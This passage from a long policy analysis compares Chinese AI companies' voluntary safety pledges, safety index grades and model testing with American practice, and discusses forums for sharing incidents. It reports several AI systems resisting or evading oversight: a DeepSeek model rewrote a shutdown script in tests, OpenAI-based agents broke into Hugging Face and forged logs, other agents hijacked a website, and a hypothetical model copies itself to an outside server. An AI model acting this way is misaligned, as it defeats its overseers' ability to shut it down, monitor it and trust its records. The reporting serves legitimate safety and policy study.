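The Seoul text may have had more influence on Chinese companies that never signed it than on those that did. Singer finds passages in the AIIA commitments that are close, and sometimes identical, to the Seoul wording, and he thinks the Seoul text directly inspired the Chinese pledges.

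## The Chinese industry's own safety pledges

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and 14 other Chinese companies signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (the AIIA commitments) in December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit. The AIIA commitments cover much more of the Chinese industry than the Seoul commitments do. Of the six Chinese companies with the highest AI revenue in September 2026, all but Moonshot signed, and those five earn about 91% of the six companies' total.

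Some names are hard to recognise in the English list. ByteDance signed through its cloud business, Volcano Engine. MiniMax appears under its legal name, Shanghai Xiyu, and DeepSeek is translated as "DeepQuest". Z.ai, Baidu, Huawei, iFlytek, SenseTime and 01.AI also signed, as did the payments company Ant Group, the security company 360, the image-recognition company Megvii and the software company Fourth Paradigm. The remaining two signatories are the state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Xiaomi and Meituan, whose models became popular later, are not on the list.

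The AIIA is an industry consortium, but the government has a large part in running it. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology guides the alliance and also oversees CAICT, the think tank that announced the commitments. CAICT is the alliance's secretariat, and its president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general, according to *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (汪, 2025). A former vice minister, Wang Jiangping, chairs the alliance's strategic committee. He and a serving ministry official attended the alliance's plenary meeting in February 2026, according to SESEC's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026*.

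The same overlap appears in CAICT's research. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding notes in his newsletter, ChinAI, that CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety had four authors, who came from CAICT, the AIIA, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security.

### The text beside the Seoul commitments

The AIIA commitments have six clauses. The table compares them with the Seoul text and has separate rows for two subjects that the AIIA text covers in its clause on safety teams.

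| Subject | AIIA commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Safety teams | A responsible leader and a specialised team | Named people with responsibility and resources |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" risk baselines | Thresholds, with no development or release if the company can't get the risk below them |
| Open source | "Appropriate" safety measures | No specific promise |
| Testing | Before each release or update | Before release and, where appropriate, before and during training |
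| Data | Protection against tampering, leaks and unauthorised use | No equivalent |
| Infrastructure | Regular simulated attacks and a plan for incidents | Protection of unreleased weights |
| Transparency | Disclosure of safety measures and of each model's abilities, limits and risks | The same kinds of disclosure, plus a published safety framework by February 2025 |
| Research | Risks of new applications such as agents and robots | Risks of frontier models |

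The AIIA text's biggest omission is a threshold that would stop a release. It refers to baselines, but in computer security a baseline is usually a minimum standard of protection, not a maximum level of danger. The text doesn't require a company to publish its baselines or say what it will do if a model fails to meet them. A company could find that its model gave real help to people making biological weapons, add safeguards it considered appropriate, publish the weights and arguably still comply with the pledge.

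The testing clause also directs attention to different problems. It commits companies to red-teaming, in which experts attack a model to find out how it fails. For large models, however, it prioritises understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. It doesn't mention weapons or cyberattacks. Testing whether a medical chatbot gives sound advice won't reveal whether the same model can help someone make a virus.

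The Chinese text is stricter in other respects. It applies to a signatory's AI models in general, which closes the Seoul text's loophole for companies that trail the frontier. It also requires tests before updates, which matters because a developer can change a model considerably without renaming it.

Its promise on open source is the most relevant addition, since most leading Chinese developers publish their weights. The Seoul text has no such promise, as Singer notes. But "appropriate" could mean anything from a warning in the licence to a decision not to publish. Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 would presumably count, and much weaker measures might too.

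The clauses on data and infrastructure partly reflect the Chinese word *anquan*, which means both safety and security. They are the most detailed part of the document, covering encryption, access controls and the deliberate corruption of training data. They are probably also the easiest to keep, because China's data laws already required much of this. Despite their detail, neither clause mentions the theft of model weights. This omission matters little for models that a company will publish anyway, but it leaves a gap for Alibaba's closed models and for any model a company considers too dangerous to release.

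*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) makes the pledge sound stronger. It quotes signatories as promising continuous testing, including "alignment checks", which test whether a model pursues the goals its developer intended. The quoted words don't appear in the alliance's English text of the six clauses, so they may come from another document or a very free translation.

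### The July 2025 version

Yu presented a revised text, the China AI Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 26, 2025. It came out under the name of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions that acts as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, but CAICT still led the work. According to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, a newsletter about the conference, the first five commitments are unchanged from the earlier version.

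The sixth commitment now includes preventing the misuse of AI "in high-risk scenarios". Zhang and colleagues think this may refer to catastrophic misuse. Yu warned at the same session that people could misuse advanced AI in connection with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so CAICT clearly had such dangers in mind. But the text doesn't name them, and it drops the earlier version's references to agents and robots.

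A new seventh commitment covers international cooperation, including exchanging experience in assessing risks, as well as public education and wider access to AI. The revisers evidently had foreign readers in mind, since the English version calls self-discipline essential for gaining "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only the trust of society. This fits the Carnegie Endowment's judgement that the government supports CnAISDA mainly because it wants a part in global discussions.

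The revisers did not add thresholds to the industry's pledge, although they had a Chinese example to draw on. The Shanghai AI Laboratory helped present the new text, and the framework it released with Concordia AI that month sets red lines for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. Crossing a red line can lead to restrictions on developing or releasing the model, according to Zhang and colleagues.

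Five companies joined the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and the security companies Sangfor and Qi An-Xin. None of them is a leading developer of frontier models, so they did not make up for Moonshot's absence. Phone makers' signatures may still be useful, because these companies decide which AI models run on hundreds of millions of devices.

### The dispute over DeepSeek

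Elmgren, Singer and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers that DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent" from the second round of commitments. That suggests the most famous Chinese developer changed its mind only seven months after signing. A commenter on the article called it highly misleading, saying that the July document was just the AIIA's plan for future work, so companies had not signed it yet, and that DeepSeek and others had recently disclosed how they were carrying out the original pledge.

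The commenter seems to be right that DeepSeek didn't withdraw. According to Concordia AI, CAICT's website then listed five new signatories in addition to the original 17, which included DeepSeek. The original 17 probably didn't have to sign again.

The July text repeats five commitments almost word for word and calls itself a code of conduct, so "work plan" describes it poorly. Some of the confusion comes from the text, which is written on behalf of the "members" of CnAISDA, mostly research institutions, rather than a list of companies. Zhang and colleagues say that the five newcomers signed the updated version but don't say which of the older signatories endorsed the changes. The 2026 International AI Safety Report still referred to 17 companies, according to China Daily.

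If DeepSeek did decline to endorse the new version, it avoided only two vague promises, one about misuse and one about international cooperation. Its disclosures matter more than its endorsement. CAICT began collecting examples of how companies carried out the commitments in March 2025, and summarised 43 of them on its website in July. Concordia AI found these summaries fairly generic, with little detail about any one company. They may well include DeepSeek's practices, as the commenter says, but an outsider couldn't use them to check whether DeepSeek had kept its promises.

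DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to carry out cyberattacks, which the 2024 pledge did not clearly require. It hasn't published the results, though signatories promised in the pledge's transparency clause to tell the public about a model's potential risks.

### CAICT as tester

CAICT said in July 2025 that it would work with the signatories to put the commitments into practice through disclosure and testing. The most obvious tool for this is its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests for Chinese models. The first version, in April 2024, covered unusual subjects such as whether a model seeks power or is hostile to humanity. But the results published in early 2025 dealt only with hallucination, the tendency of models to make things up, according to ChinAI. In a later round of tests, all 15 models had hallucination rates above 10%.

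CAICT also tested 15 programming models from Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and reported in November 2025 that two were high-risk. One of its concerns was how often people without expertise could get a model to produce complete attack code. That concern is much closer to the severe risks in the Seoul text than anything in the AIIA's testing clause is.

In February 2026 CAICT released a second version of the benchmark, which covers deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26* (2026) reports that the tests announced for the first half of the year included only some of the new subjects. The first results covered agents that run on phones and other devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many had trouble refusing unsafe tasks.

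CAICT has usually published its results without naming the companies. It may learn that a signatory's model is dangerous and press the company privately to fix it, which would be useful. But competitors and customers can't respond to a failure if they don't know which company's model failed.

In July 2026, Chinese authorities started building a safety benchmark for large models. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that the risks they had in mind included data leaks and hallucinations. Neither problem is trivial, but testing for them does little to help a developer decide whether to withhold a model altogether.

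### Pledges about agents

Since the start of 2026, most new Chinese pledges have covered agents, programs that use an AI model to carry out a series of actions with little supervision. In early February, thirteen companies signed agent-safety commitments led by the AIIA. An agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly in China soon afterwards, and several government agencies warned that attackers could use it to steal data. The AIIA responded by collecting good practices from cloud providers and testing their security. Starting with cloud providers is sensible because a few of them host most of the business.

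In July 2026 Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed a pact on how AI agents collect and use personal data. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) attributes it to the China Internet Association, also known as the Internet Society of China. CAICT was also involved in this pact, and its chief engineer, Wei Ran, explained the main requirements, according to 凤凰网's *《智能体个人信息保护自律公约》发布 连尚集团等31家企业为首批签署方* (2026). The article presents the pact as a response to the government's latest five-year plan.

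The most recent pledge is the Self-Discipline Convention on AI Agent Development, which CAICT and 19 other organisations issued on November 4, 2026. 凤凰网's *国内头部20家单位联手！《智能体发展自律公约》正式发布* (2026) names 18 of the 20, including Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei, Xiaomi and ByteDance's Chinese video business, Douyin. DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot and MiniMax are not among the 18.

Some of the convention's safety wording is more specific than that of the AIIA commitments. According to 崔 (2026), in *热点回应丨智能体安全互联有了自律公约*, companies are to develop risk assessment, monitoring and automatic cut-offs for agents that behave abnormally, and to share information about risks and deal with them jointly. Under the convention, these measures are meant to prevent agents from exceeding their authority, leaking private data or getting out of control.

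Sharing risk information and handling problems together would make companies deal directly with one another, which is unusual in the Chinese pledges. Companies also have a practical reason to cooperate, because agents from different companies increasingly need to work together. If Tencent's agent hands a task to Alibaba's, each company has reason to care about the other's safeguards.

Safety is only part of the convention, however. Four of its eight measures are about connecting agents, making them compatible, using them across the economy and sharing the technology widely. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese Tech Giants and State Academy Issue National Self-Discipline Pact* (2026) reports that the founders promised to accept oversight from industry associations and the public. This promise is less demanding than it sounds, because a government-linked association organised the drafting and the public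 has no obvious way to see what happens inside the companies.

Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance have made at least three safety pledges in two years. ByteDance signed two through Volcano Engine and joined the third through Douyin, which leaves some doubt about whether the pledges bind the whole company, including the people who train its models.

### Whether this is self-regulation

The Chinese word for these pledges, *zilü*, is closer to "self-discipline" than to "self-regulation". It suggests that each company keeps itself in order, rather than that companies police one another. The idea has been used on the Chinese internet since at least 2002, when the Internet Society of China launched a pledge in which companies promised, among other things, not to publish material that could endanger state security. The companies that signed, including Yahoo's Chinese business, were largely agreeing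 to censor material on the government's behalf.

The companies that helped draft the agent convention were responding to a government instruction. *中国信通院、腾讯、蚂蚁、阿里、抖音等共同起草发布智能体发展自律公约* (财经网, 2026) reports that the convention carries out a task in a government policy on agents, to "strengthen industry self-discipline".

Such pledges can also become law. In 2019 and 2020, AIIA working groups led by CAICT officials made recommendations and drew up an earlier self-discipline pledge. Singer writes that the recommendations laid the foundation for China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, which took effect in 2022 and 2023. If the AIIA commitments followed the same timetable, binding rules could arrive in 2027. The State Council's 2026 legislative plan called for faster progress on AI legislation, according to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, an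 analysis of the agent policy.

That precedent may not extend to a limit on releasing models. Recommendation algorithms and deepfakes affect what the Chinese public sees, which the government has long wanted to control. A rule against releasing dangerous models would hold back companies that the government wants to succeed abroad. Zhang and colleagues find that existing Chinese rules mostly address harmful content and ordinary security problems. They want regulators to require every frontier developer to test for catastrophic risks and have a safety framework with thresholds.

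State backing could make the promises stronger in two ways. It makes the number of companies less of a problem, to begin with. Seventeen companies form 136 pairs, but if each one answers to CAICT, 17 relationships are enough. A ministry can also punish one company without ending the agreement for everyone. In the repeated game described earlier, suppose that a company caught breaking the rule immediately pays a penalty F, and that the others carry on as before. Keeping the rule is then worthwhile if

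q·F ≥ t − r

With the original payoffs (t = 5, r = 3) and a quarter of breaches noticed, the penalty F must be at least 8. The value a company puts on the future, δ, no longer matters, so even an impatient company has reason to comply. Chinese regulators could easily impose a penalty that large by withholding approval for a new chatbot.

So far this strength is only potential. The AIIA text sets no penalty, and CAICT's anonymous test results suggest that CAICT would rather help companies improve than expose them. A company might still fear displeasing the ministry, but it would probably worry most about the ministry's main concerns, such as data security and embarrassing output.

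The main reason to see the pledges as an instrument of government policy is that CAICT, which both promotes them and checks compliance, belongs to a ministry whose job includes making the industry grow. The companies' promises are likely to change when the government's priorities do. If officials wanted a powerful model released quickly, its developer could hardly refuse by citing a pledge that the ministry had sponsored.

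The US government has also played a role in American companies' pledges. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), companies intended to keep their promises until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. That resembles the AIIA pattern, but Congress never passed such regulations, and the administration that obtained the promises left office in January 2025. California has since required large frontier developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, so in the US, too, some voluntary practices have become law.

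The accord that six American companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is even closer to the Chinese model. 央广网's *多家美科技企业签署人工智能安全自律协议* (2026), from China's state radio network, describes it as *zilü*, the word Chinese companies use for their own agreements. Trump also signed the accord and called it morally binding, though it provides no penalties. Unlike the AIIA commitments, it names cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also commits the companies to meet regularly to work out standards.

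Still, American companies are more independent than Chinese ones. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and Anthropic's chief executive publicly asked for a slowdown that the president rejected. DeepSeek seems unlikely to do the same in China. This independence lets American companies promise more than their government wants, but also weaken those promises later, as several have done.

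The AIIA commitments therefore provide little evidence about whether Chinese developers would restrain one another on their own. They show that the ministry can get most of the bloc to sign a common text. If the ministry wanted a threshold for dangerous models, it could probably get signatures for one, and it could press Moonshot to join. An American company trying to predict whether DeepSeek will hold back a dangerous model should probably give the ministry's wishes more weight than DeepSeek's pledges.

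## What companies on each side do in practice

Pledges don't reliably show what companies do, but several groups have studied conduct more directly by comparing what companies publish, how their models respond to dangerous requests, and which tests they run. The leading American companies do better on most measures, but their lead is much larger in documentation than in some tests of the models themselves. In the second half of 2026, several Chinese companies also took safety steps that no agreement with American companies required.

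### Grades from the AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the AI Safety Index, whose Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies. The Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind it, collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, mostly from public documents, news reports and benchmark results. It also sent each company a 35-question survey. Outside reviewers graded the companies in the domains they knew best and chose how to weight each indicator themselves. The overall score is the average of the six domain grades on the US grade-point scale, from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+).

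| Domain | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- | F | F | F |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F | C- | C- | D- |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D | D- | D- | F |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F | F | D- | F |
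| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D | D | D | D- |
| **Overall score** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.47 |

The five American companies in the index average 1.78 and the three Chinese ones 0.74, but the American scores differ from one another by more than the gap between those averages. Anthropic scored four times as high as xAI, which came below both Z.ai and Alibaba. Mistral, the only European company, came last with 0.33.

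The gap between American and Chinese companies depends heavily on the domain. Converted back into points, the American companies' letter grades average about 1.8 in risk assessment, and the Chinese companies' average zero. In current harms, the averages are 1.5 and 1.4. The three American leaders still do better there, averaging 2.2, but Meta and xAI pull the American average down.

For risk assessment, the reviewers looked for documented tests of dangerous abilities and found almost nothing to assess at the Chinese companies. The current harms domain, which is the closest to how models behave, covers scores on safety benchmarks, protection against people who retrain a model to remove its safeguards, and the company's record of incidents. Alibaba's models did better on the benchmarks than the reviewers had expected.

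The near-tie in scores for current harms may make the Chinese companies look better than they are. Reviewers marked down OpenAI and Google over lawsuits about users' deaths, Meta over a $375 million jury finding on children's safety, and xAI over reports that people used Grok to make sexual images of minors. American courts and newspapers publicize such cases, and similar harm in China might get much less attention.

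The leading American companies also have serious gaps in their safety testing. None of the nine companies tested its flagship model with a human uplift trial, which compares how well people do a dangerous task with and without the model's help. Such a trial is probably the most direct way to learn whether a model would help someone make a weapon. Almost no company had a truly independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that one kind of outside testing finished only after "some period of broad internal use" of the model.

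Z.ai fell from a D in the winter edition to a D-, and DeepSeek fell from a D to an F. The Institute added two indicators and a reviewer between editions, so a small drop doesn't necessarily mean that a company became less careful.

### What Chinese companies publish about their tests

Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety results alongside any release over the past year, according to Concordia AI's July 2026 report on the state of AI safety in China, which Thorbecke cites. She also cites its estimate that Chinese researchers' monthly output of frontier AI safety papers rose by roughly 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. China evidently has a growing number of people who could do this testing, even if half of these companies don't publish results.

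Counting individual models gives a far lower figure. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found safety results for 31 models, only nine of which had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813 models.

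The two findings are compatible because a company needs only one release with safety results to count among Concordia AI's five, while SemiAnalysis counts every release, an average of 95 per company. Some of those models date from 2021, when hardly any company published tests for dangerous abilities. Without the same count for American companies, we can't tell from the 3.6% how large the gap is. Publishing only nine results at launch is harder to excuse, because customers and governments could check safety results for only about one release in a hundred when it came out.

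Companies document their agents poorly in both countries. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, based on public sources and correspondence with developers. Only one of the five Chinese agents in the index had a documented safety framework. Five is such a small sample that, even if it were random, the true share among Chinese agents could be anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

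Across all 30 agents, most of them not Chinese, the researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries on safety. Only four agents came with safety tests of the agent itself rather than the model it runs on. The researchers asked two experts on China to check for agents and documents that English-speaking researchers might miss. The researchers didn't test any agents themselves, so an empty entry may mean that a company did no safety work or that it didn't publish what it did.

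American companies usually disclose less than Chinese ones about how they build their models. According to Fudan University's summary of the 2026 AI Index (Stanford University's yearly survey), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish their training code, parameter counts or dataset sizes. Such disclosure helps outsiders study a model but doesn't replace a safety test.

The Future of Life Institute's choice of indicators favours American disclosure practices. Three of its four governance indicators concern whistleblowing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. One information-sharing indicator is whether a company reports to a G7 scheme, and China isn't in the G7. Another is whether the company answered the Institute's survey. These are reasonable expectations, but a Chinese developer could fail to meet any of them and still test its models carefully.

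### How the models behave

Testing a model directly avoids much of this bias, and such tests provide stronger evidence against Chinese companies than the current-harms grades do. According to an article in Just Security, a site about national security law and policy, CAISI's testers asked one of DeepSeek's models for help with hacking and online scams, including hijacking webcams and running romance frauds, and it never refused. Comparable American models refused nearly all of these requests.

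CAISI belongs to a government that treats Chinese AI as a rival, but Chinese testers have found weaknesses too. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT rated two of the 15 programming models it tested high-risk, nine medium-risk and four in lower categories. CAICT didn't test American models alongside them, so its results don't show which country's models are safer.

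Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform tests whether US and Chinese models can help with cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons, and whether they show signs that people might lose control of them. It combines a model's abilities with the strength of its safeguards into a risk index, so a very capable model can have a low index if it reliably refuses dangerous requests. In early results, the GPT and Claude families kept low indices in every area. DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax models showed early spikes in cyber risk that later came down.

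The platform's more recent results are worrying for both countries. In May 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. By August, the risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI had launched a new version of the platform in July, so changes in the tests may account for part of the increase.

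The most detailed public test of a Chinese model appeared on November 26. DeepSeek paid Concordia AI a fee agreed in advance to assess the August version of its V4 Pro model, and had no power to change or block the findings. *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) compares the model with its April predecessor, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in five areas: cyberattacks, biology, chemistry, manipulation and loss of control. Concordia AI tested V4 Pro with and without guardrails, the extra protections a company can add when it runs a model itself.

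The abilities of DeepSeek's model were less dangerous than those of the best closed and open models in all five areas. It could help people find and exploit security flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests, but that doesn't prove it could help someone make a pathogen. A human uplift trial would test whether it could.

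The model's safeguards were weaker than one might expect from its modest abilities. When the testers kept adapting their attempts to bypass them, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Adding guardrails restored 18 to 47 points, depending on the area. In tests where the model could avoid being shut down, it rewrote the shutdown script 40% of the time without guardrails and 12% with them.

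The shutdown figures warrant some caution because the model often showed signs of recognising that it was in a test. But guardrails clearly matter, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without them. DeepSeek can therefore run a fairly safe service while giving away a much less safe model.

### The Shanghai framework

Chinese developers don't have to borrow an American safety framework, because Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published one in July 2025 as an example for them to follow. Their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework has two thresholds for each risk. A yellow line gives early warning, and a red line marks a risk that the framework treats as unacceptable. A company would use it roughly as follows:

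1. Before training, it predicts the model's abilities from scaling laws, the regular patterns that relate computing power and data to performance.
2. Before release, it tests the model for dangerous abilities.
3. If the model is below the yellow line, the company releases it and keeps monitoring it.
4. If the model is between the lines, the company strengthens its protections and controls who can use it.
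5. If the model crosses the red line, the company suspends development, release or both.

The biological red lines include "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents", according to Zhang and colleagues. The recommended tests include WMDP-Bio, multiple-choice questions meant to indicate hazardous knowledge, and LAB-Bench, which covers practical research skills such as interpreting figures and planning experiments.

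A test score isn't enough to show whether a model has crossed a line like that. A model may know more than a biologist about how a virus works and still be little help to an amateur without a laboratory. Two companies could get the same score and reach opposite conclusions. American frameworks have the same weakness. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that companies rarely set numerical thresholds.

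When the framework was new, the laboratory used it to assess leading models in seven areas, including deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. Every model fell in the green or yellow zone, and none crossed a red line. Those results are now well over a year old, and models' hacking ability in particular has improved greatly since then.

No leading Chinese company appears to have publicly adopted the framework. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had published no framework of any kind by June 2026. The laboratory trains its own models, known as InternLM, so if it assessed other companies' models it would be judging its competitors. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) found little public evidence that the laboratory has legal power to demand access to those models before release.

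DeepSeek has perhaps come closest to using the framework, by hiring one of the organisations that wrote it. But European law may have influenced the assessment as much as the framework did. The assessment uses the EU's term "systemic risk", and its five areas closely match the four kinds of catastrophic risk in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, with chemical and biological risks counted separately. A company that wants European customers has a good reason to commission such a report whatever American companies do.

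### New steps and the compliance habit

The most noticeable change in 2026 was in how companies handle models that are good at hacking. Z.ai partly followed the American leaders by withholding GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts its temporary restrictions with those of OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploiting security flaws. Registration can continue to keep attackers out after two weeks, as long as the checks on users work.

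The US government required some of the American restrictions. Within days of Fable 5's public release in June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend it, citing national security. Similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's Sol.

In October, Concordia AI reported that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's usefulness for cyber offence and that ByteDance had created a new safety department. If Moonshot's limits work only in its own app and API, they won't affect people who download the weights.

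ByteDance's new department may partly fulfil the company's AIIA commitment to have a specialised safety team. Its influence depends on whether it can stop a product that executives want to release, and American companies haven't clearly given their safety teams this power either. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers criticised OpenAI for letting its leaders override its safety advisory group, and they couldn't tell which internal body at Google DeepMind could halt a release without the executives' agreement.

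Graylin left the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July with a less encouraging impression. The leading Chinese developers he describes generally treat safety as compliance with rules they already find burdensome. He found that companies paid little attention to chemical, biological or nuclear misuse, and that loss of control was largely absent from their priorities. This is one visitor's account of conversations with mostly unnamed people, but it fits the index reviewers' complaint that Chinese developers defer to their government.

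His co-author Triolo, who attended the same conference, was more optimistic. He saw a maturing network of Chinese institutions that could test advanced models, and thought concern was spreading from politically sensitive content to hacking, weapons and loss of control. Both accounts can be right, because Triolo was mainly describing research institutes and Graylin was describing companies. The institutes may eventually influence companies, but their existence doesn't show that Alibaba or Moonshot will follow their advice.

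Several people in Shanghai told Graylin that American chip controls make Chinese models less safe by leaving companies with less computing power for testing. They are probably partly right, but the argument also serves the interests of people who want more chips. Testing a model takes far less computing power than training it, and the outside assessment of DeepSeek needed only access to its API.

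Compliance also motivates American companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. The two sides differ largely in what their laws cover. A Chinese company that does only what regulators require will test thoroughly for forbidden content but may never test whether its models help users make biological weapons. That could change fairly quickly if the rules change. In September, Concordia AI reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss of control and AI-assisted biology as risks.

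### What the public record misses

Chinese companies submit safety assessments to regulators before releasing public services, so they may do more testing than they publish. The Future of Life Institute tried to account for this by giving its reviewers a summary of Chinese rules for each domain. It noted that companies can face fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover, so these rules have more force than a typical voluntary promise.

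But those filings probably contain few of the missing results. According to Zhang and colleagues, the national standard for these assessments covers 31 kinds of risk, in areas such as content, discrimination, commercial fairness and reliability. The Institute found no binding national rule that explicitly covers frontier risks. A company could complete every filing without testing whether its model helps people make weapons, and if it did run such a test, it would have little obligation to disclose the results.

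Outsiders can read hundreds of pages about how American companies like Anthropic or OpenAI tested a model, but they usually can't repeat the tests under the same conditions, because the companies control access and run extra safeguards around the model. When a Chinese company publishes a model's weights, anyone with enough computing power can test the model without the company's permission, and the company can't change the copy being tested. Government testers at NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, were able to run GLM-5.2 through the same simulated network attack as Kimi K3. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, six steps short of Kimi K3.

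So outsiders can learn a good deal about what Chinese models can do but not much about how Chinese companies decide to release them. For American companies it is closer to the reverse. The table shows how this affects some practices that have spread, at least partly, without an agreement between the two countries' companies.

| Practice | Where it has spread | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
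| Limiting access to models that are good at hacking | OpenAI and Anthropic; Z.ai for two weeks; Moonshot to some extent | When the weights appear, and whether unapproved users can get access |
| Paying for outside safety tests | The American leaders; DeepSeek | Published results, but not tests that a company keeps private |
| Training models to refuse dangerous requests | Both countries, with large differences in strength | Refusal rates, and how easily users can get around them |
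| Testing for dangerous abilities before release | Routine at the American leaders; uneven in China | A model's abilities after release, but not whether the company tested it beforehand |

Even without an agreement, companies evidently copy one another in dropping precautions as well as in adopting them. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all dropped earlier bans on military use of their models. Several also weakened their promises to pause, and one of the index's reviewers thought Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks "across the board".

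Practices inside a company are the hardest to check. The Institute didn't try to grade how well companies protect their weights from theft, because companies rarely disclose enough to judge. Outsiders also can't easily see what a company does with a powerful model before releasing it, and they can't find out by testing the published weights months later.

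## Where companies from both countries could agree on rules

Companies can copy a rival's precautions without speaking to the rival, but only the precautions they can see. After news that OpenAI and Anthropic were restricting their best hacking models, Z.ai did something similar. Z.ai couldn't learn from the news how either company guards an unreleased model, or what went wrong in an unpublished test. Rules about such things probably need a forum where companies from both countries can talk.

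### What a shared forum would have to do

If a Chinese developer is testing a new model and finds that the model has copied itself to an outside server, the developer first needs to know whether it has promised to report this. Companies could easily disagree about a copy that an engineer deleted within seconds, so they would have to agree in advance on what counts as a reportable incident.

The developer would then have to warn the others quickly and in useful detail. This didn't always happen in 2026, even in America. A September Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *US, China to discuss AI safety risks, cooperation on cyberattacks*, describes how nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July and tried to cover their tracks by forging logs. Another group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German website in the spring and turned it into a bulletin board for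 other agents, but Reuters revealed this only in September. When an AI system can forge the victim's logs, other developers depend heavily on the company that ran it for an accurate account.

After a warning, the other companies would want to test their own models for the same behaviour and compare results. Even identical tests can give different results by chance. Suppose two laboratories each give a model 41 tasks, the number of Chrome flaws in the British and American test of Kimi K3, and the model succeeds about half the time. Each laboratory's score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 41), or about 8 percentage points, so the two scores could differ by 20 points even if neither laboratory made a mistake. To keep chance differences within about 5 points, each would need to run nearly 800 tasks. The companies could use a forum to agree on such details before any of them accuses another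 of cheating.

Finally, somebody would have to respond if the others found out that the developer had kept quiet. The forum could expel the developer, stop sending it warnings, or publish what happened.

A forum could also help by preventing false alarms. In the repeated game described earlier, with its original payoffs, if companies notice a quarter of breaches and wrongly conclude in 10% of rounds that somebody cheated, restraint lasts only if δ is at least 0.95, which means companies must expect the game to last about 21 rounds. Halving the rate of false alarms lowers the threshold to 0.87, or about 8 rounds. So a channel that only cleared up misunderstandings could make a burdensome rule much easier to keep.

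The table compares the main existing venues on these four tasks.

| Venue | Who takes part | Common terms | Incident reports | Comparing tests | Response to breaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | American companies | Technical reports on testing | Among members | Shared methods | No published penalty |
| AIIA | Chinese companies, guided by a ministry | AIIA commitments | Promised for agents | CAICT tests, usually without naming companies | No published penalty |
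| CnAISDA | Chinese research institutions | Possible | No | Some members test models | No |
| MLCommons | Companies from both countries | Categories of hazard | No | Yes | No |
| Unofficial dialogues | Mostly scientists, with some companies | Draft red lines | No | Discussion only | No |
| US–China government dialogue | Officials | Still undefined | Channel agreed in September 2026 | Planned exchange of methods | No |

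### Industry bodies

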